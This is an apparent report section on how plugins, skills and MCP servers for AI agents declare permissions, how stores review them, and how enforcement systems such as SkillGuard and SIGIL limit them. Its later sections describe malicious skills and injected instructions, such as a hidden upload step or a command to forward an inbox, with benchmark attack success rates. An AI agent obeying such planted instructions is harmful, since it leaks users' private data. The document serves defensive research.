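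A checker that reads only descriptions is the easiest to mislead, because the developer writes all of its evidence. Access to the code helps, particularly if conventional software extracts some of the facts. Such software can detect a connection to an outside server regardless of how persuasively the description explains it. But if a language model then decides whether the connection is justified, it is again reading the developer's explanation.

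## What store reviewers catch

Unlike a user or a program that reads only descriptions, a store reviewer can try the receipts plugin on a test mailbox before anybody installs it. Whether review makes up for what users miss depends on what reviewers test and how much developers can change after review. The most direct evidence comes from voice assistants, because researchers submitted apps that broke the rules and counted how many the stores accepted.

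### Rule-breaking voice apps

Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant have let outside developers publish voice apps. Amazon calls its apps skills, but they are unrelated to agent skills. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues describe submitting 615 apps that each broke one of 55 content or privacy rules. For example, some collected children's names without a privacy policy, and others contained advertisements or promoted tobacco.

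| Store and category | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon accepted 193 of the researchers' 234 apps (82%) at the first attempt. It rejected the other 41 but accepted them after the researchers resubmitted them with the violations still present, which brought the acceptance rate to 100%. The first-attempt rate is therefore a better guide to how a careless developer would fare, while the final rate is a better guide for a developer who keeps resubmitting.

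All the submissions broke a rule, so the experiment doesn't show how many acceptable apps either store would have rejected. Google may have been better at spotting violations, or it may have rejected more apps whether or not they broke a rule. In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues tested published apps automatically and found violations in 11.2% of 54,055 Alexa apps and 3.1% of 5,583 Google apps. The lower rate suggests that Google's review did some good, though the two stores may also have attracted different developers.

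Reviewers' decisions were inconsistent. Amazon rejected one app twice for the same offensive content, gave a different explanation each time, and accepted it on the third attempt with that content unchanged. Google accepted and rejected identical copies of another app.

Amazon also relied heavily on a form in which developers stated whether their app collected personal information. It rejected apps whose developers admitted breaking a rule, but was likely to pass those whose developers denied it. One children's app asked for the user's full name, although its developers had stated on the form that it didn't collect personal information. Amazon's testers, whether people or programs, encountered this contradiction when they entered full names at the app's request, and Amazon still certified the app.

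Reviewers could not read a voice app's code, because it runs on the developer's server. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this architecture has made certification seemingly intractable. Many MCP servers work the same way, so their reviewers have to judge the software without reading its code.

*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined Amazon's review process and collected 90,194 voice apps from seven national stores. Amazon's checks included whether an app's basic functions matched its description and whether any required link to a privacy policy worked. A working link does not show that the policy is adequate, and 23.3% of the apps that requested permission to use sensitive data had a policy that did not fully cover the data requested.

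Some developers avoided the permission system. An Alexa app could request a phone number through a permission, but it could also ask the user for the number aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues confirmed that 166 apps asked aloud for names, phone numbers or other details covered by a permission, and 99 of those had no privacy policy.

Amazon reviewed an app again if its developer changed its configuration or the phrases it recognised, but not if the developer changed the code on the server. The researchers built a trip planner and, after Amazon approved it, changed it to ask for users' phone numbers without triggering another review. Both studies are more than five years old, and Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks.

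### Privacy labels that stores do not verify

Developers fill in the privacy labels for their own apps, and *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2024) states that Apple does not validate the labels. Researchers have audited labels by running apps and comparing the data the apps send with the data their developers declared.

*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) tested 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset for 20 minutes each. It compared each app's network traffic with its label, privacy policy and privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that Apple has required since May 2024 to help with its own review. It found at least one disclosure violation in 188 apps (58.0%). That figure covers all three documents, so the error rate for labels alone may be lower. Most of the undisclosed transfers involved third-party code, which was also the main source of omissions in the reasons Chinese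 apps gave for requesting permissions.

A study of Android apps found far fewer errors. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) reports that 7.7% of 2,441 apps from the Spanish Google Play store sent data that their label omitted. But each test lasted only five minutes, and the researchers caution that they could compare only a few categories of data with the labels. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. These estimates are too far apart to give a reliable error rate for Google's labels.

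Silva and colleagues also found potential accesses to sensitive data in the code of popular Android games. The games' labels covered only 36.4% of these accesses, while their privacy policies covered 66.8%. Some of the code may never run, and developers don't have to declare data that stays on the phone, so not every gap is a false declaration.

Store reviewers could find some problems without running anything, because developers publish both a label and a policy. Silva and colleagues found that the two disagreed for about 53% of 7,770 games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Bello and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one mismatch in more than 90% of 6,051 apps. That figure is probably inflated, because the study compared 28 items per app and relied on a language model to read the policies. If the model got 5% of the items wrong at random, about three quarters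 of apps whose documents fully agreed would appear to have a mismatch. The study's finding that the documents disagreed on about a third of individual disclosures is more informative. A real mismatch would give a reviewer grounds to question the developer, though it doesn't show which document is wrong.

Labels can also go out of date. *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should* (Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 926,240 apps in Apple's store for four years. Developers changed the labels of only 51,364 (5.5%). Many of the others may have had nothing to change, but some developers described third-party code as a black box in surveys and interviews, which may lead them to report less than their apps collect. The changes developers made brought labels little closer to the apps' privacy policies.

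### Current rules for agent directories

OpenAI began accepting apps for review in December 2025, according to *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Its directory now lists plugins that contain skills, MCP servers or both. A developer who submits a plugin with a server must verify their identity and supply a description, a privacy policy, and test prompts with the expected responses. If the server requires a login, they must also provide a demo account with sample data. OpenAI copies the tools' names, descriptions and argument lists from the server.

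OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each tool's description to explain what the tool does, when to use it and any side effects. Developers must also set three labels for whether the tool only reads, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it can reach the public internet or arbitrary recipients. In the receipts plugin, the mail search tool would be read-only. The mail sending tool would count as destructive, because nobody can unsend a message, and as open to arbitrary recipients. Developers can't use the labels to specify that the plugin should write only to the accountant.

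The guidelines also limit permission requests to what the plugin needs, which an auditor would want to check, but how OpenAI tests this is less clear. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* state that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a listing doesn't show that a person examined the plugin. The page gives four common reasons for rejection: a server that OpenAI can't reach, test prompts that fail, personal data in the results that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and labels that don't match what the tool does. The last two show that OpenAI compares some declarations with behaviour. The list doesn't include requesting too much access to an account. The guidelines no longer require developers to justify their labels, although the page on server review still describes how to write the justifications.

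Anthropic has similar rules for its directory. It requires narrow descriptions that match what each tool does, at least three example prompts and a test account with sample data. It also requires one label for tools that only read and another for tools that modify or delete data. According to its developer checklist, Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing through a web service. Separating the two should make requests easier to judge, because a user can allow the receipts plugin to search mail without also allowing it to delete messages.

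Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select some of the most useful connectors for "Verified" status, for which a reviewer tests every tool. Anthropic tells users that even this testing "isn't a security audit". Before a user connects a Community connector, Claude shows a reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

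Claude can run a tool labeled read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before using one labeled destructive. A false read-only label could therefore remove an approval prompt, and a Community connector may have been reviewed only by an automatic scan. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* reports that missing labels are the most common problem, accounting for 30% of rejections. A program can easily detect a missing label, but detecting a false one requires finding out what the tool does.

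### Updates after approval

The two companies treat later changes differently, as the table shows.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or new description of an existing tool | Goes live after automated checks | Goes live when the developer deploys it |
| New server code behind an unchanged description | No resubmission | No resubmission |
| New skill files in a plugin | Developer submits a new version for review | Automatic validation and security scan, sometimes a human reviewer |
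| New display name for a connector or plugin | Developer submits a new version for review | Needs another review |

OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions from each listed server and compares them with the published ones. If a changed definition fails the automated checks, users keep the old one. But OpenAI has a copy of only the definition, and users' requests still go to the developer's live server. The developer of the receipts plugin could leave the description of `search_emails` unchanged while altering the code to copy every receipt to an advertiser. This would break OpenAI's rules, but comparing definitions would not reveal it. Lentzsch and colleagues found much the same weakness in Amazon's process.

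Anthropic lets developers add, change or remove a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. A developer needs approval to rename a connector, but not to give it a new tool that deletes mail. If the developer labels that tool correctly, Claude will still ask the user before running it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" of servers. The current version omits those words, and Anthropic's directory policy mentions "ongoing reviews" without giving a schedule.

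Skills are easier to recheck because the store can scan the new files. For a remote server, the store would have to repeat its tests at unannounced times and watch where the data goes. Even then, it could miss behaviour that affects only some users.

### Whether review makes up for what users miss

One clear advantage of review over asking each user is that a single rejection protects everyone, including the large majority who never read permission lists. Google rejected 233 of the 381 apps that Cheng and colleagues submitted. Stores can also remove listings later, as skill marketplaces did with malicious skills that researchers had reported.

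Reviewers may also have equipment and expertise that developers lack. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025) reports interviews with app developers in China, where stores test apps for privacy violations. A store's test showed that one developer's app collected additional data on a particular Huawei phone, which the developer's own tests had not shown. But each store writes its own specifications and builds its own tools, so the same app can pass at one store and fail at another.

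A reviewer can also compare similar products. Someone who has examined twenty receipt plugins would probably notice one that asks to delete mail, though none of these studies tested how well reviewers do this. The comparison would fail if most of the twenty asked for more access than they needed. AutoCog had the same weakness because it learned which permissions were normal from existing apps.

The main difficulty is that developers supply much of the evidence. They write the description, set the labels, choose the test prompts and fill the demo account. A reviewer who runs only those prompts on a mailbox of sample receipts will learn whether the plugin can file receipts, but not what it would do with a bank statement. Stores could reduce this dependence by using their own prompts and test accounts and, where they can, recording what leaves the server. That takes time, and the two voice-app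 stores alone had more than 100,000 apps in 2020. Automatic scanners can handle such numbers, but they miss many problems and often give conflicting results.

Review seems most useful for catching plainly false labels, undisclosed data in a tool's results, and requests that have nothing to do with the product. It is much worse at catching access that is only somewhat too broad, or code that changes after approval. Users may not realise that review has these limits. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 voice assistant users and concluded that they trusted the platforms more than the certification process justified. If a store listing makes people less careful about what they approve, that could offset some of the benefit of a superficial review, though the survey did not measure whether this happens.

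## What existing declaration formats can express

A reviewer who has to rely on the developer's own account could at least ask for it as a declaration, which lists the powers the software needs in fixed, machine-readable fields. Several such formats already exist for phones, online accounts and agent tools. They differ in how much they help an auditor answer four questions: what a request would permit, whether the task needs that much, whether the declaration is true, and whether anything limits the software to what it declares.

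### Declarations in phone apps

An Android app can use only the protected capabilities covered by the permissions listed in its manifest, because the system blocks all others. A reader can learn that limit without trusting the developer. However, the manifest doesn't record what the app will use the data for or who will receive it. Once a user allows access to contacts, the app can use them for backup, advertising, or both.

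Privacy Enhancements for Android, a research project funded by the US defence agency DARPA, adds some of this information. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (Hong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a file in which developers declare pairs such as "location for advertising" or "contact list for backup". Developers pick each purpose from a short list and state whether they or a third party will use the data. The phone shows these pairs on its permission screens, so a user can allow a permission for one purpose and refuse it for another.

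The project uses a fixed list because free text is hard for programs to check. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that the list can be short. After inspecting more than a thousand apps by hand, they found only about ten main purposes for location and ten for contacts. A program can compare a declared purpose with clues in the app, such as an advertising library that reads the location, but Hong and colleagues describe these inferences as best guesses. The format also doesn't cover what developers do with data after it reaches their servers. For example, Unrollme could have truthfully declared that it collected receipts itself without mentioning that it would pass them to its parent company.

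Apple requires developers to give reasons for using a narrower set of functions, which apps could misuse to recognise a particular device. According to SecurityWeek, these include reading file timestamps, the time since the phone started, free disk space and the list of active keyboards. For each kind of function, the developer selects one or more approved reasons. According to WWDC Notes' *Get started with privacy manifests*, one approved reason for reading free disk space is to check for enough room before writing a file.

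Apple's *Describing use of required reason API* requires developers to declare why their apps call certain functions, such as those that report free disk space, and allows them to use the results only for the declared reasons. Since May 2024, the App Store has not accepted apps that omit a required reason. Third-party components must include their own declarations, which is useful because app developers often don't know what those components do. A store can find a missing reason by scanning the code for calls to these functions. A false reason is harder to detect because the phone returns the same disk-space figure however the app uses it.

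### Access to online accounts

Account-connection screens commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without learning its password. The program's developer picks permissions, called scopes, from the provider's fixed list. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) points out that scopes work for a request such as reading a person's profile, but not for paying 45 euros to a particular merchant or writing to a single file.

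Their standard lets a program send a structured request instead. Each request has a type defined by the provider and can specify actions, kinds of data, server locations, a particular resource and a level of privilege. Providers can add their own fields. In the standard's main example, the request is for a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A and includes the merchant's account number.

When a request has several values in several fields, it covers every combination of them. A request with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" would let a program write to the contacts, even if it only needed to read them. To avoid this, the developer has to send one request for reading contacts and another for writing photos. Longer lists make the problem worse. A request with three actions, four data types and three locations has ten entries but covers 36 combinations, so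 a program that needs five of them receives 31 it doesn't need.

The provider must reject any request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. When giving consent, the user can narrow the request, for example by choosing which bank accounts it covers, and the servers that hold the data then enforce what the user approved. The standard therefore handles permissions and enforcement well. But its common fields don't include a purpose, and a provider that added one could not control how a program used the data after receiving it. The standard also leaves the design of the consent screen to each provider, so the screen could describe a precise request vaguely.

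### Hints about agent tools

MCP has a much smaller vocabulary. A server's developer can give each tool four optional yes-or-no hints, which the specification calls annotations. MCP gives defaults for these hints and some ways an application could respond to them.

| Hint | Default if missing | Possible response by an application |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads | No | Skip the approval prompt if yes |
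| Destructive | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| Safe to repeat | No | Retry after an error if yes |
| Reaches outside systems | Yes | Check the output for untrusted text if yes |

*Tools*, part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, requires applications to treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. The developers chose to call every label a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it.

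Even an honest developer may find the hints ambiguous. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email adds a message without deleting anything, so the developer of the receipts plugin could reasonably mark the sending tool as non-destructive. OpenAI's directory would require the tool to be marked as destructive.

In March 2026, MCP had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features, although the charter of the group reviewing annotations refers to six. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. Another covered governance and user interfaces. The other three each proposed a single hint. One of these, `secretHint`, would presumably identify secrets such as passwords.

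Some of the proposals would help applications spot dangerous combinations of tools. MCP quotes a suggestion to label tools that read private data, tools that see untrusted content and tools that can send data out. The runtime would then block any session from doing all three, or ask the user first. The receipts plugin normally does all three, since it reads private mail, strangers can write to the mailbox, and it sends messages. A strict ban would stop it from working, so the application would have to ask the user before the plugin sent anything.

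MCP's maintainers advise against using annotations where safety depends on them being true. They recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

### Why `allowed-tools` is not a limit

The Agent Skills format has an optional field called `allowed-tools`, which lists "pre-approved" tools. The field is experimental, and support for it may vary between agents. It is easy to mistake for a restriction, and one online guide, *Allowed Tools*, calls it a "safety boundary" that confines a skill to the actions its user has authorised.

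In Claude Code, a skill's tool list turns off approval prompts for the listed tools until the user's next message. All other tools remain available, so a shorter list may produce more prompts but doesn't reduce what the skill can do.

Suppose the receipts skill lists only `Read`, the tool for opening files, but its instructions also tell the agent to upload those files with a shell command. A user whose settings require approval for shell commands would see a prompt, but one who had already allowed all shell commands would not. Anthropic warns that a skill can use its tool list to grant itself broad access, and Claude Code can apply that list even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted.

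Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field removes tools while a skill is active, but the restriction ends when the user sends another message, even though the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. The common format has only six fields, and `disallowed-tools` is not one of them. Anthropic's website rejects uploaded skills that contain any other fields, so authors who distribute skills there must leave the restriction out.

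The `allowed-tools` list also can't name credentials or environment variables. Its entries are the names of tools, sometimes with a pattern for the command. For example, `Bash(git:*)` pre-approves shell commands that start with `git`, a version control program, but an author can't declare that `git` will use a login key stored on the computer. Once an approved script is running, it can also read the session's environment variables without making another tool call, so the list has nothing to match.

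Authors can mention credentials in the free-text compatibility field or add their own entries under "metadata", but an agent's software acts only on entries it has been programmed to recognise. Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave the metadata field as an example.

### The manifest OWASP proposes

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of security risks from a software security non-profit, recommends rejecting any skill that doesn't declare the files, network connections, shell access and tools it needs. The common format has no place to declare all of these, and few authors fill in even its list of tools, so OWASP also outlines a new format. Authors would state the exact file paths the skill may read and write, the internet domains it may contact, whether it uses a shell, and its risk level. They would also include a hash, a short fingerprint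 calculated from the package's contents.

The hash would let a store or runtime detect a changed file, and a list of domains is more informative than a yes or no for network access. But restricting domains does not necessarily restrict recipients. If the receipts plugin could contact only Google's mail service, it could still email anybody, because every message would go through that service. The proposed format also has no fields for purpose, duration, credentials or actions that need confirmation.

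OWASP's example manifest also seems to contradict itself. It declares no shell access but requires `curl` and `jq`, which agents normally run through a shell. A program could catch this kind of contradiction by comparing the manifest's fields, but that wouldn't reveal a skill that declared no network access while its script contacted an outside server. This is why OWASP also recommends testing skills in a sandbox and enforcing the declared permissions while they run.

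Until agent software supports the format, adding these fields to a skill will restrict nothing. Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognise without reporting an error, so someone reading the manifest could believe limits were in force when they weren't. A provider using Rich Authorization Requests would have to reject a request with an unrecognised field, which is safer because the developer would find out.

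The table compares the formats. Its last column shows which of the four audit questions, shortened to permission, need, truth and enforcement, each format helps to answer.

| Format | What it names | Who fills it in | Does it restrict the software? | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android manifest | Permissions from a fixed list | App developer | Yes | Permission, enforcement |
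| Privacy Enhancements for Android | Permissions, purposes, first or third party | App developer | Permissions yes, purposes only partly | Permission, need, enforcement in part |
| Apple's required reasons | Kinds of function and approved reasons | Developer of the app or component | The store rejects missing reasons, but the phone doesn't limit later use | Need |
| OAuth scopes | Broad kinds of account access | Developer, from the provider's list | Yes | Permission, enforcement |
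| Rich Authorization Requests | Actions, data, locations, resources and the provider's own fields | Developer, sometimes narrowed by the user | Yes | Permission, enforcement |
| MCP annotations | Four yes-or-no properties | Server's developer | No | Permission, roughly |
| `allowed-tools` | Tools that need no approval prompt | Skill's author | No | None reliably |
| OWASP's proposal | Files, domains, shell access and tools | Skill's author | Only if a runtime enforces it | Permission |

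None of these formats can establish by itself that a declaration is true. Enforcement makes this less important for powers, because an Android app can't use a permission that its developer didn't declare. Enforcement doesn't help with purposes, since software can't easily check what another program will use a piece of data for.

### The receipts request as a declaration

The receipts plugin's original request was "I need access to your email to organise your receipts and keep your accountant up to date." Suppose the user wants the plugin to send the accountant a monthly spreadsheet. A full declaration could look like this:

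| Field | Reading receipts | Sending the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Search and read messages | Send one message a month |
| Data | Messages in the "Receipts" folder | A spreadsheet of dates, shops and amounts from those messages |
| Recipient | The plugin's mail server and the company that runs the agent's model | The accountant's address, entered by the user, plus the same two companies |
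| Purpose | Filing receipts and adding up expenses | Bookkeeping and tax returns |
| Duration | 12 months | 12 months |
| Needs confirmation | Nothing | Every message, with its attachment |
| Software version | Version 2.1, with a hash of its files | Version 2.1, with a hash of its files |

The two columns are separate grants, for the same reason that a developer has to separate reading contacts from writing photos. A single grant covering both actions and both kinds of data would also allow the plugin to send the original receipts. With separate grants, a user who prefers to email the accountant themselves can refuse the second and keep the first.

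Filling in the recipient field also reveals recipients missing from the original sentence, which mentioned only the accountant. If the mail server runs on the developer's machines, the developer receives every message it fetches. The company that runs the model receives whatever text the model reads.

Different people and systems would have to check each field, and some of the entries would remain promises.

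| Field | Who could check it, and how | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The mail provider can refuse other kinds of call | Nothing for the mailbox, though the session may have other powers |
| Data | The provider, or a program in front of the mailbox, can refuse messages outside the folder | That the spreadsheet contains only the listed details, unless software checks its contents and origin |
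| Recipient | The user can confirm the address, and the provider or runtime can block others | That the developer and the accountant won't pass the data on |
| Purpose | A reviewer can compare it with the plugin's features and network traffic, and a regulator can investigate later | All of it |
| Duration | The provider can make the credential expire | That everyone will delete the copies they already hold |
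| Needs confirmation | The runtime can hold each message until the user answers | Nothing, if the plugin has no other way to send mail |
| Software version | A store or runtime can compare the hash with the installed files | That the code on the developer's server hasn't changed |

The purpose is the only field for which the user has to rely entirely on the developer's word. The other fields can be enforced, but the user still has to trust the developer if the developer does the enforcing, for example by having their own mail server block messages to other addresses. With Google's current scopes, a separate program outside the plugin would have to enforce the limits on the folder and the accountant's address. Researchers have built prototypes that enforce limits of this kind.

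The declaration also loses some of the meaning of an ordinary sentence. A mail provider can restrict a plugin to one folder, but it can't judge which messages belong there. If the user's mail filter puts a pharmacy receipt in the folder, the plugin can read it and include the amount in the spreadsheet. A sentence such as "Only the receipts my accountant would want" is therefore worth keeping beside the fields, to guide the user in setting up the folder.

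A matching hash confirms only that the user has the same files somebody reviewed, and the reviewer may have missed something in them.

### A request to run shell commands

Suppose the developer adds the line "Run shell commands to extract amounts from PDF receipts". Unless something else restricts the shell, this line makes most of the declaration's other limits ineffective, even though it looks as complete as the other lines because it names an action, a kind of data and a purpose. A general shell command can normally open any file the user can, start other programs, connect to the internet and use credentials stored in the session. It could read receipts outside the approved folder and upload them to a stranger without using the plugin's mail tools.

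None of the agent formats describes this power well:

| Format | Accurate entry for a general shell |
|---|---|
| MCP annotations | Not read-only, destructive, not safe to repeat, reaches outside systems |
| `allowed-tools` | `Bash` |
| OWASP's proposal | `shell: true` |

The MCP entry is the same as the default for a tool with no annotations, so a developer who labels a shell tool honestly gives an application no more information than one who leaves out the labels.

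Restricting the shell to certain commands can still permit a wide range of actions. The `allowed-tools` example in the Agent Skills specification includes `Bash(git:*)`, but `git push` can upload a whole project to another server, and `git` can also start other programs. A rule that allows all Python commands is even broader.

A better declaration would name one exact command. Claude Code's documentation describes a skill that pre-approves only the command that runs a particular script from the skill's own folder. For the receipts plugin, that script could take a PDF and return the amounts. A reviewer could read the script, and the hash would show if anybody changed it. But the script would still run with the session's powers, so a mistake or a hidden upload that the reviewer missed could do as much damage as any other command.

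A declaration is therefore more useful if it states what a command may affect rather than what the command is called. For the PDF script, it could allow reading one folder and writing one spreadsheet, with no network access or credentials. A sandbox would apply those limits to the script and every program it started. OWASP gives a simple example that runs a skill's script in a container, a kind of sandbox, with the network switched off. The auditor could then worry less about the command's wording, though the script could still put false amounts in the spreadsheet.

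The receipts plugin could also inherit a shell from the session without requesting one. MCP's maintainers warn that a single planted instruction could cause any agent with an unrestricted shell to leak data, whether the shell came with an MCP server or with the agent itself.

Some agents need a general shell, particularly for programming, where nobody can list every command in advance. An accurate declaration would be something like "This agent can do anything you can do on this computer". That is easy to understand, but it gives a reviewer almost nothing to compare with the task. The reviewer would instead have to examine the sandbox, or each command as the agent proposes it.

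### Detail and readability

More detail can make a request easier to understand. "Pay €123.50 to Merchant A" is narrower and clearer than "Make payments from your account". Permission to send the monthly message to the accountant has the same advantage over a general permission to send mail. But when a program needs many such permissions, the exact list soon becomes too long to read.

Hong and colleagues designed what they call a zooming interface, which presents each combination of permission, purpose and user of the data as a card and groups similar cards together. A person can view the groups or open one to see the individual cards. Grouping matters most for apps that send data to many third parties, because a separate card for each would overwhelm people.

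Grouping can also hide the most important detail. Most people surveyed by Shen and colleagues didn't realise that Android's phone permission group included access to the phone's unique identifier. A summary of the receipts declaration should therefore never put "read one folder" and "run shell commands" together under a heading such as "Manage receipts". The summary would be safer if it showed the most dangerous power in each group and if the runtime wrote it from the declared fields. If the developer wrote it, the user would again have to judge a sentence.

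According to MCP's maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while companies adopting agents want a much richer set of annotations. In March 2026, no MCP application displayed the existing annotations in its approval prompts, so adding more would not have helped users directly. More annotations could still have helped a program enforce a company's rules.

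A user who has approved version 2.1 of the receipts plugin mainly needs to know what version 2.2 adds, but software can't always find the difference by comparing the text of the two declarations. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that "write" may include "read" on one service and not on another, and that a privilege called "admin" may cover everything. Their standard therefore has no general method for comparing two requests.

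The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up descriptions of each provider's request types, which could make the fields easier to interpret. A provider would still have to define which powers include others before a program could reliably tell the user that, for example, the new version can now delete mail.

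## Trials of systems that turn requests into enforced limits

Researchers have recently built and tested several systems that could limit the receipts plugin to, for example, one mail folder and one recipient. Some derive the limits from a manifest the skill's author writes, some from a sentence the user writes, and some from the task the user gives the agent.

### From a sentence to a limit

Suppose a user writes, "Let the plugin send my accountant the monthly totals." A system that enforces this request must complete five steps, and errors can occur at each one.

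| Step | For the receipts plugin | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the intended scope | The user wants one spreadsheet a month to go to one person | The user forgets to state a limit, or a planted instruction adds a purpose |
| Translate it into rules | Allow `send_email` only to the accountant's address | The rule is too broad or too narrow, or names the wrong tool |
| Show the rules to someone | The user reads them and agrees | A summary hides a detail, or the user agrees without reading |
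| Check each action | The runtime compares every call with the rules before it runs | The software misjudges what a call does, or the plugin has another way to send data |
| Record the result | A log stores the call and the decision | The log stores the agent's own account of the action, which may be false |

Later steps usually don't correct earlier mistakes. If the translated rule allows mail to anyone at the accountant's firm, the runtime will follow that rule and allow a message to the wrong employee, and the log will record the action as permitted.

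Many agents lack the fourth step. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but don't check each call by default. With such a framework, a developer could give the receipts agent a mail tool or withhold it, but would have to write extra software to limit who receives the mail.

### Limits from a skill's manifest

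*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against the permissions declared in its skill's manifest. Each entry in the manifest names a capability, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and states whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also limit the capability, for example to a single folder. Before a tool call runs, SkillGuard identifies the capability it needs and looks for a matching entry.

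For a shell command, a small agent first reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they require. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that uploaded the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because it needed to post data to the web, which the manifest didn't declare.

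Pan and colleagues tested 50 cases from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing a malicious instruction. They ran each case on three coding agents, with the instruction either disguised as part of the work or inserted openly. The table shows results first without SkillGuard and then with it. The last column covers legitimate tasks in the runs with disguised attacks.

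| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39, then 27 of 50 | 28, then 18 of 50 | 39, then 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12, then 3 of 50 | 24, then 7 of 50 | 40, then 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2, then 1 of 50 | 3, then 2 of 50 | 29, then 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53, then 31 of 150 | 55, then 27 of 150 | 108, then 100 of 124 |

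SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its protection was strongest on Codex, where all eight lost tasks also occurred. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked some legitimate steps there because the manifests didn't list every capability the work required. Average running time on Codex nearly doubled, from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because the agent replanned after each refusal.

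The test favored SkillGuard because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, from the safe version of each skill. An attacker who publishes a skill also writes its manifest, and could declare that the backup step needs the web. The researchers also put SkillGuard at a disadvantage by automatically approving every request that a manifest declared. They call their results a lower bound because a real user might refuse some requests. I don't expect users to add much protection, given how often people approved harmful actions in the experiments with agents.

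Some attacks succeeded because they needed only declared permissions. One malicious email skill contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding requires the same capabilities as ordinary sending, so SkillGuard could not distinguish the two. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document that the agent was supposed to edit. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to particular domains, but this, like OWASP's proposed manifest, doesn't limit who receives the mail.

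AgentBound applies a similar idea to MCP servers. According to Pan and colleagues, it combines a manifest modelled on Android's with software that enforces the manifest at run time. It controls what a server can do, but not the instructions that a skill loads into the agent. For the receipts plugin, it could restrict the mail server but not the skill's instructions.

An accurate manifest can still list more capabilities than a task requires, so *SkillScope* compares a skill's actions with the user's current task instead. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and code, then restricts those the task doesn't require. It identified over-privileged skills with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.53%. It confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, or 9.6%. Its restrictions reduced excessive actions during tasks by 88.56%, and the agents could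 still complete their legitimate work.

### Keeping the limits attached to the reviewed files

A manifest is of little use if somebody changes the skill after a reviewer approves it. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a registry called SIGIL that ties each manifest to its skill. A developer submits a skill with a manifest that lists its tools, the data it may use and limits on its behaviour. At least five auditors vote on it, and the votes of auditors with a good record count for more. If they approve it, the registry stores the manifest with the skill's contents or a hash of them, in a form that reveals any later change.

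Whenever an agent needs the skill, a loader checks that the contents match the approved version. It then compares the manifest with the tools and data the user has authorised. In tests, the loader rejected all 250 altered copies of approved skills. The local checks took less than half a millisecond, and looking up a skill in the registry averaged 51 to 157 milliseconds, depending on the type of database.

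When a request involves several skills, SIGIL allows by default only the tools that every loaded skill declares. A tool that only some of them declare needs the user's explicit approval. The same rule applies to data.

Suppose the user loads the receipts skill together with a backup skill:

| | Receipts skill declares | Backup skill declares | Allowed by default | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
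| Tools | Search mail, send mail, read files, write files | Read files, write files, upload files | Read files, write files | Search mail, send mail, upload files |
| Data | "Receipts" mail folder, accounts folder | Accounts folder, photo folder | Accounts folder | "Receipts" mail folder, photo folder |

If the user has authorised the entries in the "Allowed by default" column, the agent can read and write files in the accounts folder without asking again. It would need approval to upload or email the accounts, so the backup skill can't quietly use the receipts skill's permission to send mail.

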